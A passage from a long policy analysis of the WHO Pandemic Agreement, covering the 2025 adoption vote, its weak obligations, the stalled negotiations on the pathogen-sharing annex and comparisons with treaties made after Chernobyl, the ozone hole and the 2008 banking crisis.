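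The abstaining countries were Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. (Third World Network (2025), citing unnamed sources, lists Guatemala instead of Egypt.) They had different reasons:

- Italy, Russia and Slovakia objected on grounds of sovereignty. Gobbi (2025), in *Global health*, points out that the text Italy declined to support has clear safeguards against interference in national decisions.
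- Iran and Paraguay wanted to see the annex first. Bulgaria did too, and it also criticised the articles on prevention.
- Poland said that it had to complete its national procedures before agreeing.
- Egypt complained of a lack of consensus and of opaque conduct by some parties before the decision.

Some of the countries that abstained had spoken in favour of the agreement. Jamaica had just welcomed it on behalf of 22 countries in the Americas, and Driece, speaking for the Netherlands, had said he appreciated the outcome. Hungary, a close ally of Trump, supported the text and said it did not infringe sovereignty. Several delegations from developing countries were privately angry about having to vote at all, and some called it "nonsensical drama", according to Third World Network.

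Fifty-nine of WHO's 194 members, including the United States, did not vote. Delegates watched in silence as Health Secretary Kennedy, in a video sent to the Assembly, called WHO "moribund" and described the American withdrawal as a wake-up call for other health ministers.

### What the adopted text requires

For countries that ratify it, the agreement will be binding. They must, among other things:

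- make national plans for preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics
- strengthen the authorities that approve vaccines and medicines, and keep public information on approved products up to date
- monitor their own preparedness
- report periodically on how they carry out the agreement

Most other duties include a phrase such as "as appropriate" or "within the means and resources at its disposal". This wording makes a breach hard to prove, but it also lets countries with very different budgets accept the same text. Without it, many poorer governments would probably have refused the duties on health systems and surveillance.

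The agreement's wording is weakest on the conduct that did the most damage to COVAX. During a pandemic, each country "shall consider" setting aside part of its purchases for countries in need. It "should avoid" holding stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed what it expects to need in a pandemic emergency. On export restrictions, members only recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. The zero draft would have committed them not to interfere unduly with trade in the raw materials for medicines. A government that hoarded vaccines or banned their export, as several did in 2020 and 2021, could argue that it had complied with these provisions.

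No court or committee can punish a member for breaking the rules. Two countries in a dispute can go to arbitration only if both agree in writing. After belonging for two years, any member may withdraw with a year's notice.

The agreement will enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Sixty is fewer than half the number of governments that voted for it, and a ratification by the EU would not count in addition to those of its member states. The agreement opens for signature only once the Assembly has adopted the annex, so no government can ratify it yet. WHO's Constitution gives members eighteen months to act on a treaty, and that period ends in November 2026.

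In the meantime, the Assembly's resolution urges governments to follow the agreement voluntarily if WHO declares a pandemic emergency. According to *Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest*, Helen Clark, who co-chaired the Independent Panel, advised countries to examine their national procedures now so they could ratify quickly.

### What the extra year bought

The extension let negotiators complete the main text, which was unfinished in May 2024. They settled the wording on technology transfer and prevention, and took the definition of a pandemic emergency and the financing mechanism from the IHR amendments.

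There is little sign that the extra year produced stronger obligations. Negotiators had already dropped the 5 per cent spending floor by March 2024 and did not restore it. The 20 per cent share for WHO was already in the zero draft. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues consider the final prevention provisions much weaker than the EU had proposed. Agreement also depended on postponing the annex, so the extra year did not resolve the main dispute behind the delay.

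The extension may have done some harm, since the United States left during it. If countries had adopted a treaty in May 2024, the Biden administration would have taken part, but the United States would probably not have stayed in for long. American negotiators helped to finish the IHR amendments that June, and the next administration rejected them. The extra year gave governments a text to build on, but the substance it added was mostly compromise wording.

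### Success for diplomacy, or a weak text?

The main argument for calling the agreement a success is that members reached it in difficult circumstances. Wars in Ukraine and Gaza had strained the whole UN system, the United States and China were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19, and WHO was losing its largest funder. IPI Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement* (2025) takes the negotiations as a sign that multilateral diplomacy is harder than ever but also more vital. An expert quoted in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* called the agreement "a spot of light in an otherwise dark geopolitical environment". ASIL's *Building the Ship while Sailing* (2025) claims more modestly that the agreement provides at least a basis for future commitments. Members can add protocols later, which would bind only those that accept them.

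Clare Wenham, a health policy scholar at the London School of Economics who co-wrote *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime*, is much more critical. In Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025), she argues that the text avoids binding commitments on the most contested questions: money, accountability and fair access to medical products. She puts the cost of the negotiations at more than $200 million, without giving a breakdown. She also doubts that 60 countries will ratify soon, because voters want to move on from the pandemic and few politicians want to reopen the subject.

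Wenham's argument that the treaty could do harm depends on what happens after ratification. WHO would have to run a supply network and a system for sharing pathogens and vaccines, and support regular meetings of the members, with less money and without the United States. If WHO failed, governments might trust it less than if they had never given it the work. This risk remains even though the treaty places few firm duties on governments, because WHO's own duties would be considerable.

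The supporters judge the agreement against having no treaty, which was a real possibility in 2025, while Wenham judges it against what COVID-19 showed to be necessary. She is largely right about the content, because the provisions on hoarding and money would have changed little in 2021. The supporters are right that 124 votes in favour and none against was an achievement in 2025. However, voting for the agreement did not commit a government to anything, so the vote is weak evidence of how many countries will accept even its modest duties.

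Weakening the main text also made the remaining negotiations harder. Early drafts had spread the benefits for poorer countries over several articles, including those on finance and intellectual property. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues write that as negotiators removed or diluted those benefits, the exchange of pathogens for vaccines became the only part of the treaty that still offered fairness, and that both sides became less willing to compromise on it.

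## The unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines

The annex has to set the terms of an exchange. Governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that use them would make part of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO. Negotiators call this exchange pathogen access and benefit-sharing, or PABS. When states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, they gave a new working group one year to write the annex. The group missed that deadline and was still negotiating in November 2026.

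### The bargain and the 20 per cent target

Vaccine developers need samples and sequences from wherever a disease appears, often a country that makes no vaccines. Its government may fear handing over a virus and then being among the last to get the vaccine, as many poorer countries were in 2021. Article 12 of the agreement, in the text WHO published, therefore puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". All parts of the system must also start at the same time, so no country has to share pathogens under it before the benefits exist.

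The article is most precise about pandemic emergencies. Each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract giving WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its "real time production" of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. The manufacturer would have to donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the company's nature and capacity.

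Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses of vaccine a month and meets the target with the minimum donation.

| | Each month | Over six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output | 100 million | 600 million |
| Donated to WHO | 10 million | 60 million |
| Reserved for WHO at affordable prices | 10 million | 60 million |
| Left for other buyers | 80 million | 480 million |

In the earlier example of COVAX, the same manufacturer first filled rich countries' orders for 600 million doses, and COVAX received nothing until month 7. Under the target, WHO would have 120 million doses by the end of month 6, enough to give 60 million people two doses each. If WHO bought another 180 million on the open market, the last of its 300 million would still arrive in month 9, because the factory's output would be the same. But health workers and old people in poorer countries would no longer have to wait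 for everyone in rich countries.

The target has several limits. Someone has to pay for the reserved doses, and 60 million doses over six months would cost $300 million at an assumed price of $5 each. The target also applies only to companies that take part. If those companies made 60 per cent of the world's vaccine, WHO would get 12 per cent of world output, while the 92 countries that COVAX subsidised have about half of the world's people. A government can also ban the export of doses that a company has promised to WHO. Under Article 12, the annex must help manufacturers to export, but negotiators still have to decide how.

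### The influenza framework of 2011

WHO's members have made a bargain of this kind once before. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network without conditions, and the network passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, while Indonesia had no guarantee of getting any. She cited states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, which the Convention on Biological Diversity had recognised in 1992. Critics replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was adapting to people.

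In May 2007 the World Health Assembly called for negotiations on new terms. It adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, more than four years after Indonesia's refusal. The framework is not binding, but companies that receive virus samples from the network sign binding contracts with WHO. Vaccine makers must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as it is produced and reserving at least 10 per cent at affordable prices. The Pandemic Agreement's figures follow this model. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, half of its estimated running costs.

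These negotiations began because Indonesia refused to share virus samples, not because of a pandemic. The H1N1 pandemic came midway through the talks, in 2009, and rich countries again bought most of the early vaccine, but the talks still took two more years. Indonesia's leverage therefore seems to have mattered more than the alarm over H1N1, although the pandemic probably made Indonesia's complaint harder to dismiss.

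The framework was also an easier task than the annex, because it covers one type of virus and a network of laboratories that had worked together since the 1950s. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies and their governments would honour the contracts. The contracts also depend on physical samples, so a company that works only from a genetic sequence may not have to sign one. That gap has become much more serious, as Moderna showed by designing its COVID-19 vaccine from the published sequence within days.

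### Contracts with users

Article 12 already requires contracts between WHO and participating manufacturers, but it does not say that everyone who uses a pathogen or its sequence must sign one first. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the start of the September 2026 meeting wanted standard contracts setting out the terms of access and what users must provide in return. Pakistan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said that voluntary contributions and goodwill could not replace the link between access and these obligations. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, did not want to depend on improvised negotiations during a pandemic.

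The EU opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised their "transactional approach". European countries with large pharmaceutical industries warn that compulsory benefit-sharing could stifle research and development, according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026). The companies want immediate access to pathogens, without negotiating terms first. In 2022 their main international association, IFPMA, offered to reserve part of production for poorer countries in future pandemics. The commitment would be voluntary, and would depend on governments providing money and keeping borders open to trade.

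Indonesia, which now speaks for an alliance of developing countries called the Group for Equity, replied to the EU that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". The developing countries have the better argument about manufacturers, because the experience of 2021 gives them little reason to rely on voluntary sharing when doses are scarce. The EU's worry is more reasonable for university scientists and small laboratories, most of whom will never sell a vaccine. A contract could address much of this worry by requiring only users' names until they have a product to sell.

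### Anonymous access to sequences

WHO can hold users to contracts only if it knows who they are. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, which largely gives the developing countries' side of the July 2026 talks, reports that developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences and says this would make effective benefit-sharing impossible. That is slightly too strong, because a regulator learns what a vaccine contains and could often tell which sequence its maker had used. But a company that had not signed a contract would still have no obligations to WHO.

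Supporters of anonymous access can point to the early weeks of COVID-19, when scientists around the world used a genome that anyone could download. Large public databases such as GenBank work this way. GISAID, the database that received most of the world's coronavirus genomes, instead requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. Some scientists have complained about how GISAID grants and withdraws access, but laboratories shared millions of genomes through it, so registration need not slow sharing. Article 12 calls for both "traceability measures and open access to data" and leaves negotiators to reconcile them.

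The African Group wants much tighter control. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the group's "federated model", under which countries or regions would always hold the pathogen samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept a data access agreement with the country or regional centre that held them, and also sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Algeria, speaking for the group, said that countries would not trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

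This model would give poorer countries firm control over what they can offer, but it could slow research. A company comparing variants from five regions might need five data agreements as well as its contract with WHO. Standard terms that companies accepted before an outbreak would remove most of the delay.

Sequences are easy to copy, and no design can fully solve that problem. If one laboratory posts a sequence openly, a company can use it without signing anything. Pakistan has replied that "availability somewhere" is different from timely, lawful and traceable access under an agreed system. Companies may prefer a reliable legal source, but few would give up a fifth of their output for it if a free source were just as good. The contracts will therefore work only if nearly all countries share through the system. Governments could instead require their own companies to share output wherever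 the sequence came from, but Article 12 contains no such duty.

### Which pathogens to share, and when

The draft annex defines a pathogen with pandemic potential as one that could spread from person to person in a sustained way and cause a pandemic emergency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a Third World Network article (Ramakrishnan, 2026), reports that in September negotiators provisionally accepted two ways to identify such pathogens. Known pathogens would appear on a list, and experts would assess new ones against criteria. Negotiators had not yet discussed the provisions for either method.

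They disagreed over whether the definition should say "including" or "comprised of" before these two categories. Most developed countries want "including", which would leave room for other pathogens. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", because they want to know exactly what they would have to share. A wide definition is useful for surveillance, since the next pandemic may come from a virus that nobody has listed. It is also less of a burden on countries that would mostly receive the samples.

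Countries also disagree about timing. Many, particularly developed ones, propose that governments notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and share samples and sequences on request. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the EU wants to prevent governments from keeping quiet about a dangerous pathogen on the grounds that it poses no active risk. Other countries want a national risk assessment first, because some new viruses found in remote animal populations pose no immediate danger to people.

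Negotiators seem to agree on the sequence of steps: assess the risk, notify WHO, make the material available through authorised bodies and attach a permanent identifier to each sample and sequence. But they have not agreed that any of these steps should be legally required. Developing countries are withholding that commitment until they know what benefits they will get.

### Laboratories

In the influenza network, the centres that analyse viruses and prepare vaccine strains are mostly in rich countries. Indonesia objected to losing control of its samples once they reached such centres. Governments negotiating the annex must decide which laboratories may hold and pass on samples, and whether these should form a network that WHO coordinates or, as the African Group proposes, a set of national and regional centres.

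A central network can draw on laboratories that already have high-security facilities and experienced staff. Regional centres would keep more of the work, and the skills it builds, in the countries where outbreaks begin, but many would need money and equipment that nobody has yet promised. In September the working group asked WHO's staff for discussion papers on a coordinated laboratory network and on which sequence databases WHO might recognise, and planned a session with laboratories for October. More than a year into the talks, governments were still discussing the basic structure.

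### Benefits outside pandemics

The 20 per cent target applies only in a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm that the amended IHR created. For an ordinary public health emergency of international concern, Article 12 requires the annex to include benefits, with "options" for access to products under contracts, but sets no percentage. It also lists options for other times, including training, joint research and licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

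WHO declared eight emergencies of international concern between 2009 and 2024. Arguably only two, H1N1 influenza and COVID-19, would have qualified as pandemic emergencies, so a country hit by Ebola or mpox would have had no claim to the 20 per cent. The 2026 Ebola emergency has not reached that level either.

According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause these smaller emergencies but would not commit to sharing products during them. One delegate from a developing country told him that if a pathogen is dangerous enough to share, benefits should start at the outbreak stage. That position is consistent, and it also serves rich countries, because vaccinating early can stop an outbreak from reaching them. But companies expect to earn little from a vaccine for a rare disease, so requiring them to give some of it away could make them less willing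 to develop one. Grants and guaranteed purchases could offset this, but governments would have to pay for them. Many other countries, rich and poor, suggested avoiding the dispute by keeping the list of pathogens short at first.

### American health deals that include samples

After leaving the treaty talks, the United States began to seek pathogens directly from other governments. A State Department strategy of September 2025 replaced many American health programmes with multi-year bilateral agreements. Kenya signed the first in December 2025, and more than a dozen African governments had signed by early 2026. Under draft terms that became public in late 2025, countries would send samples and sequences to the United States within days of detecting a dangerous pathogen, with no promise of vaccines in return. The signed agreements differ, and at least some leave the terms for samples to a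 separate text.

Some countries resisted. A week after Kenya signed, its High Court suspended the provisions on transferring health data. Zimbabwe broke off talks on its own agreement in early 2026, complaining that it would have to share biological resources without guaranteed access to the resulting medicines.

The deals could weaken the annex in two ways. An American company that could get a pathogen through its own government would have less reason to sign a contract with WHO, and the United States has some of the world's largest vaccine makers. Governments that depend on American money for HIV treatment may also find it hard to insist, in the annex negotiations, on conditions they have waived in their deals with the United States. The annex would not cancel the deals, because Article 24 of the Pandemic Agreement preserves duties under other international agreements.

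The deals have the advantage of bringing money for clinics and laboratories now, while the annex offers vaccines in some future emergency. A country can also send the same sample to both the United States and WHO, unless its deal forbids it. American companies would probably have had little obligation to WHO in any case, since their government has rejected the agreement. A deal would do the most damage if it let the United States pass samples and sequences on freely, because companies in other countries could then also obtain them without a contract. The African Group has proposed its strict federated model even though many of its members have signed such deals, so the deals have not yet made it give up its demands.

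### The calendar

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | The working group begins its meetings |
| March 2026 | The sixth meeting ends without a text, and states add a session from 27 April to 1 May |
| 19 May 2026 | The World Health Assembly extends the talks to May 2027 |
| 6–17 July 2026 | Seventh meeting |
| 14–18 September 2026 | Eighth meeting |
| 2–13 November 2026 | Ninth meeting |
| January, February and March 2027 | Further sessions planned |
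| May 2027 | New deadline |

KBC's *WHO members extend pandemic pact talks* reports that in March 2026 negotiators had not agreed on the nature of the contracts, the definition and distribution of benefits, or the system's governance. The same subjects came up again in July. The Assembly had allowed for a special session in 2026 if negotiators finished early, but they did not.

Heads of state added some pressure in September. The United Nations' draft declaration on pandemics, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and looked forward to "a timely conclusion" of the annex talks, but did not take a side on any of the disputes.

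When the November meeting opened, Tedros told negotiators they did not need "to design a perfect system for all time". Amprou, who had co-chaired the last stage of the treaty talks, joined the Brazilian diplomat Tovar da Silva Nunes as co-chair. When the meeting ended on 13 November, negotiators said they had made significant progress on access to pathogens and on benefits within a legally binding system, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They did not finish the annex or announce a settlement of any of the main disputes. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) records that states again promised to complete it by May 2027.

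Even if they do, the agreement will not bind anyone immediately. Helen Clark estimated in May 2026 that it could take two to three years to enter into force, because sixty countries must first ratify it. It would then take effect in 2028 or 2029, at least eight years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.

### Why nobody can sign yet

Under Article 31, the agreement cannot be signed until the annex is adopted. Annexes are an integral part of the agreement, so a government that ratified now would be accepting terms that have not yet been written.

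The rule also keeps the two sides of the bargain together, because rich countries cannot join the agreement, with its duties on surveillance, and decline the annex. They could do so if the agreement entered into force first, because members would then have to add the annex as an amendment. An amendment takes effect only if two-thirds of the members accept it, and it binds only those that do. But the rule also means that a dispute over contracts or databases delays everything else, including duties that hardly anyone opposes.

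### Whether postponing the annex saved the agreement

The case for postponing the annex is that states would probably not have reached an agreement in May 2025 otherwise. They had already missed one deadline, and the United States had left. Adoption also settled whether there would be a production target, how large it would be and whether participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts. In 2023 the target and the contracts were only proposals in a draft.

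Critics can answer that states postponed the part of the agreement that dealt most directly with the unequal vaccine supply of 2021, and that the rest has no legal force without this annex. The duties on prevention and publicly funded research would have some value of their own, so the annex is not the only part that matters. But most of those duties are weak, and any government that wanted to could follow them without a treaty.

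Postponing the annex also changed poorer countries' leverage. Once they had accepted the main text, they could no longer use prevention to bargain, but they gained stronger leverage because the whole agreement now waits for an annex they can accept. This leverage works only if richer countries want the agreement enough to make concessions. South Africa's delegate told the Assembly in May 2026 that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", which suggests that some governments would rather go without the agreement than accept poor terms. Clark, by contrast, warned that the talks get harder the longer they continue.

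The new Ebola emergency has not forced a settlement so far. Two days after Tedros declared it, the Assembly gave negotiators another year. The outbreak grew through the summer and autumn while they argued over many of the same points. Ebola threatens few rich countries, so this is a weaker test than another pandemic like COVID-19 would be. But it suggests that the dispute is about who bears the burden of sharing, and that reminding governments of the danger does little to resolve it.

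By postponing the annex, states saved the agreement, but it does not yet bind any of them. If they adopt an annex with enforceable contracts in May 2027, the two extra years will have been worthwhile. If they drop those contracts to meet the deadline, poorer countries will have promised to share their pathogens with little more assurance of receiving vaccines than they had in 2020.

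## COVID-19 compared with other crises, and why its urgency faded

The Pandemic Agreement took about 64 months from the emergency declaration to adoption, and the amended IHR took about 68 months to become binding. Both were slow compared with the response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, after which states adopted two conventions in five months. The COVID-19 timelines compare better with those of some other crises.

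### The four intervals

The table gives each interval to the nearest month. It leaves out COVAX and the fast deals of 2020, most of which needed no new binding law. No sudden crisis prompted the tobacco and mercury conventions, so they give a rough idea of how long governments take to agree without one.

| Agreement | Shock | Shock to mandate | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Entry into force to practical effect |
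| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | 22 | 42 | Not in force after 18 | None yet |
| IHR amendments of 2024 | COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | 28 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| IHR revision of 2005 | SARS alert, 12 March 2003 | 3 | 24 | 25 | 22 |
| Convention on early notification | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Convention on assistance | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
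| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 65 | 33 | 28 | 30 |
| Basel III banking standards | Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 2 | 25 | 25 (start of national rules) | At once |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Mandate came 2 months before | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| Tobacco convention | None | – | 48 | 21 | Up to 36 |
| Minamata Convention on mercury | None | – | 56 | 46 | At once |
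| No treaty | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | – | – | – | – |
| No treaty | Fukushima, 11 March 2011 | – | – | – | – |

The last column is the roughest. For the IHR, it measures the time to WHO's first decision under the new rules. For the treaties, the end point is either an early use or the first duty members had to meet, such as the Montreal Protocol's freeze on certain chemicals in July 1989.

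Some of the starting dates are also debatable. Credit markets first seized up in August 2007, and counting from then would lengthen the first interval for the banking standards from 2 months to 15. Basel III is also a non-binding standard, which regulators negotiated and each country then had to put into its own rules.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test, and explosions destroyed it. Radioactive material spread across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it on 28 April, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated body for nuclear energy, received no official notice for two days. Western European governments were angry about the silence as well as the fallout.

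Leaders in East and West soon called for a system of prompt warning. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) gives the main dates. On 21 May the agency's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts to draft two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion. According to Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the 94 delegations present acted by consensus, and 50 countries signed immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

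The experts could work this fast because much of the text already existed. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984, and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered notification. Under the 1985 guidelines, governments should report a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The notification convention uses almost the same test and lists nearly the same facts to report, such as the time and nature of the accident, the weather, and the protective measures taken.

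The guidelines also help show how much the disaster mattered. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, records that the United States tried from 1981 to 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on emergency assistance. Some were content with voluntary guidelines, and many thought a convention would intrude on matters for national governments. The same institution that had failed for several years to start negotiations on this subject finished them within months of the accident. This is better evidence that a crisis can speed up agreement than anything in the COVID-19 record, because the subject and the forum stayed the same while the shock changed governments' minds.

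Governments also had a common interest in acting quickly. About 390 nuclear power plants were operating worldwide, and most governments wanted to keep building them. At the session that adopted the conventions, Indonesia's delegate said that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake, according to IAEA records. A visible agreement could reassure voters and required little of the countries that signed it. The Soviet government could also repair some of the damage to its reputation by giving a full account of the accident and supporting the conventions.

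The agency's existing contacts also helped. About four days after the explosion, Soviet staff at its headquarters unofficially asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust in place. The Americans named a company, and GAO reports that the Soviets bought the film.

The duties that states accepted were narrow:

- The notification convention applies after an accident and does nothing to prevent one.
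- A government must report only a release that crosses or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. It makes the first judgement of that itself.
- Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside the convention, although the five nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily.
- Neither convention makes a country pay for the damage its accident causes abroad. Western European losses ran into hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation.
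- Under the assistance convention, a country that receives a request for help must answer it promptly, but it can say no.

France and Italy feared that the reporting test would permit the same delay that had followed Chernobyl. American officials replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations when data were poor, and might discourage early reports. That is a fair point about accidents in general, but it doesn't address a government that prefers to wait. The head of the Soviet delegation claimed that officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If so, the convention might not have produced an earlier warning. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said only that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

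Each convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent by signing. The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties. Six months after the notification convention took effect, the IAEA still had no detailed plan or budget for carrying out either convention, and its emergency unit had three people. But Finland and the Soviet Union had already signed their own agreement on early warning, which referred to the convention.

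Rules on how to run reactors safely took far longer. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory standards with inspections in 1986. The United States and many other members objected that this would infringe sovereignty, cost too much and bring doubtful benefits. The IAEA's members did not ask for a safety convention until September 1991. Experts negotiated it from 1992 to 1994 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*). States adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it took effect on 24 October 1996 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*). By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments had learned much more about the condition of its reactors. These changes probably did as much as the disaster to bring about the treaty.

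The safety convention is the fairer comparison for the Pandemic Agreement, because both deal with prevention and involve changes to governments' domestic practices. It was adopted 98 months after Chernobyl, nearly three years longer than the Pandemic Agreement took from the COVID-19 declaration. The convention also relies on peer pressure and reports instead of penalties.

### Crises that produced no treaty

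The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened the American public, and about 140,000 people left the area. But it released little radioactivity and did no measurable harm abroad. Other governments studied the accident and could change their own rules without relying on another country's cooperation, which they did. The accident did help later negotiators indirectly. The IAEA shifted its attention from reactor design to daily operation, began sending teams of experts to plants that invited them, and set up a system for sharing incident reports. A disaster can help people prepare for the next one even if it doesn't lead to a treaty, although the connection between Three Mile Island and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985 is only plausible.

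The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale. Six months later, IAEA members adopted a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to strengthen the rules for new and existing plants. The United States and several other governments opposed it, and in February 2015 the convention's members settled for a declaration without legal force.

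Fukushima contaminated other countries much less than Chernobyl had, so fewer governments felt wronged. There was also less left for new treaties to cover, because conventions on warning, assistance and safety already existed. A lack of new treaties after a disaster is a failure only if the existing ones are inadequate. The Swiss government thought they were inadequate, but it could not persuade enough other governments.

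The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues write that it led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance, because no institution had authority over the problem or a prepared response. The attack was also fairly easy to stop. A researcher halted its spread by registering a web domain, and a software fix had already been available for two months.

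### Ozone and the banks

Most of the work behind the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a popular example of a shock leading to a treaty, came before the shock, which was the discovery of the ozone hole. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments began talks through the UN Environment Programme in the early 1980s and adopted a framework convention in Vienna on 22 March 1985. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but the same conference asked for negotiations on a protocol that would. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica eight weeks later.

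The hole therefore can't have caused the mandate. It may well have helped negotiators to finish by September 1987, and it certainly made the subject vivid, but scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. A change in the industry's interests was probably more important. DuPont, the American company that was the largest CFC producer, backed international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible and American producers faced controls at home anyway. Secretary of State George Shultz also argued for a strong treaty inside the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation.

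Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they had used few CFCs and would have to pay more for substitutes. China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 members agreed on a fund to cover the extra costs, and both countries then joined. Welsh points out that the treaty could not work without large developing countries, so they could demand full reimbursement. Rich countries were willing to pay because ozone loss threatened their own people directly.

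The banking reforms after 2008 also built on existing bodies. The central bankers and supervisors who wrote Basel III had already produced two sets of standards. G20 leaders called for reform two months after Lehman Brothers failed, and in April 2009 they replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed partly to the crisis harming all major economies at once and partly to regulators having a good understanding of how panic had spread. Welsh adds that small groups such as the G20 can respond well to urgent problems. Fewer than 30 jurisdictions sat on the committee that wrote Basel III, compared with WHO's 194 members. Even so, the standards took 25 months to write, about the same as the main IHR amendments.

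### Whether COVID-19 beat the treaties without a crisis

From mandate to adoption, the Pandemic Agreement was 6 months faster than the tobacco convention and 14 months faster than the mercury convention. Part of this lead comes from the delay between agreeing on a text and formally adopting it. Negotiators on mercury agreed on their text in January 2013 but waited until October to adopt it at a ceremony in Japan, near the site of the mass poisoning in Minamata decades earlier. From mandate to agreed text, the Pandemic Agreement took 40 months, the tobacco convention 45 and the mercury convention 47.

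The Pandemic Agreement's remaining lead disappears when the talks are timed from the first negotiating session. It took 39 months from that session to adoption, compared with 31 for the tobacco convention and 40 for the mercury convention. WHO's members spent more than a year on preparatory work before they began negotiating the tobacco convention, whereas the pandemic negotiators met within three months of their mandate. COVID-19 seems to have shortened the preparation but not the negotiations.

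The comparison also makes the Pandemic Agreement negotiations look faster than they have been, because negotiators postponed the hardest part, the annex. If states adopt it in May 2027, the complete text will have taken about 66 months from the mandate, longer than either of the other two.

COVID-19's advantage is clearer in the time between a serious proposal and a mandate to negotiate. Michel proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020, and states agreed to negotiate 13 months later. WHO's members asked for work on a tobacco convention in 1996 and opened negotiations in 1999. Governments asked for a study of mercury in 2001 but didn't agree to negotiate a treaty until 2009. These starting points are not quite alike, but the differences in time are large.

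The record after adoption is worse. The tobacco convention took effect within 21 months, after 40 ratifications. The Pandemic Agreement, which needs 60, is still on hold pending its annex. The IHR amendments took effect faster than either treaty negotiated without a crisis, but that was because of the opt-out rule.

So COVID-19 made it much easier to start negotiations but had little visible effect on how long governments bargained. Two treaties are a small sample, and their subjects were easier in some ways. Welsh notes that WHO could help poorer countries copy tobacco policies that had already worked elsewhere, and that one country's failure to control smoking did not endanger the rest. A pandemic treaty might have taken ten years without a pandemic, but these dates do not show that the emergency greatly accelerated the bargaining.

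### Fading attention

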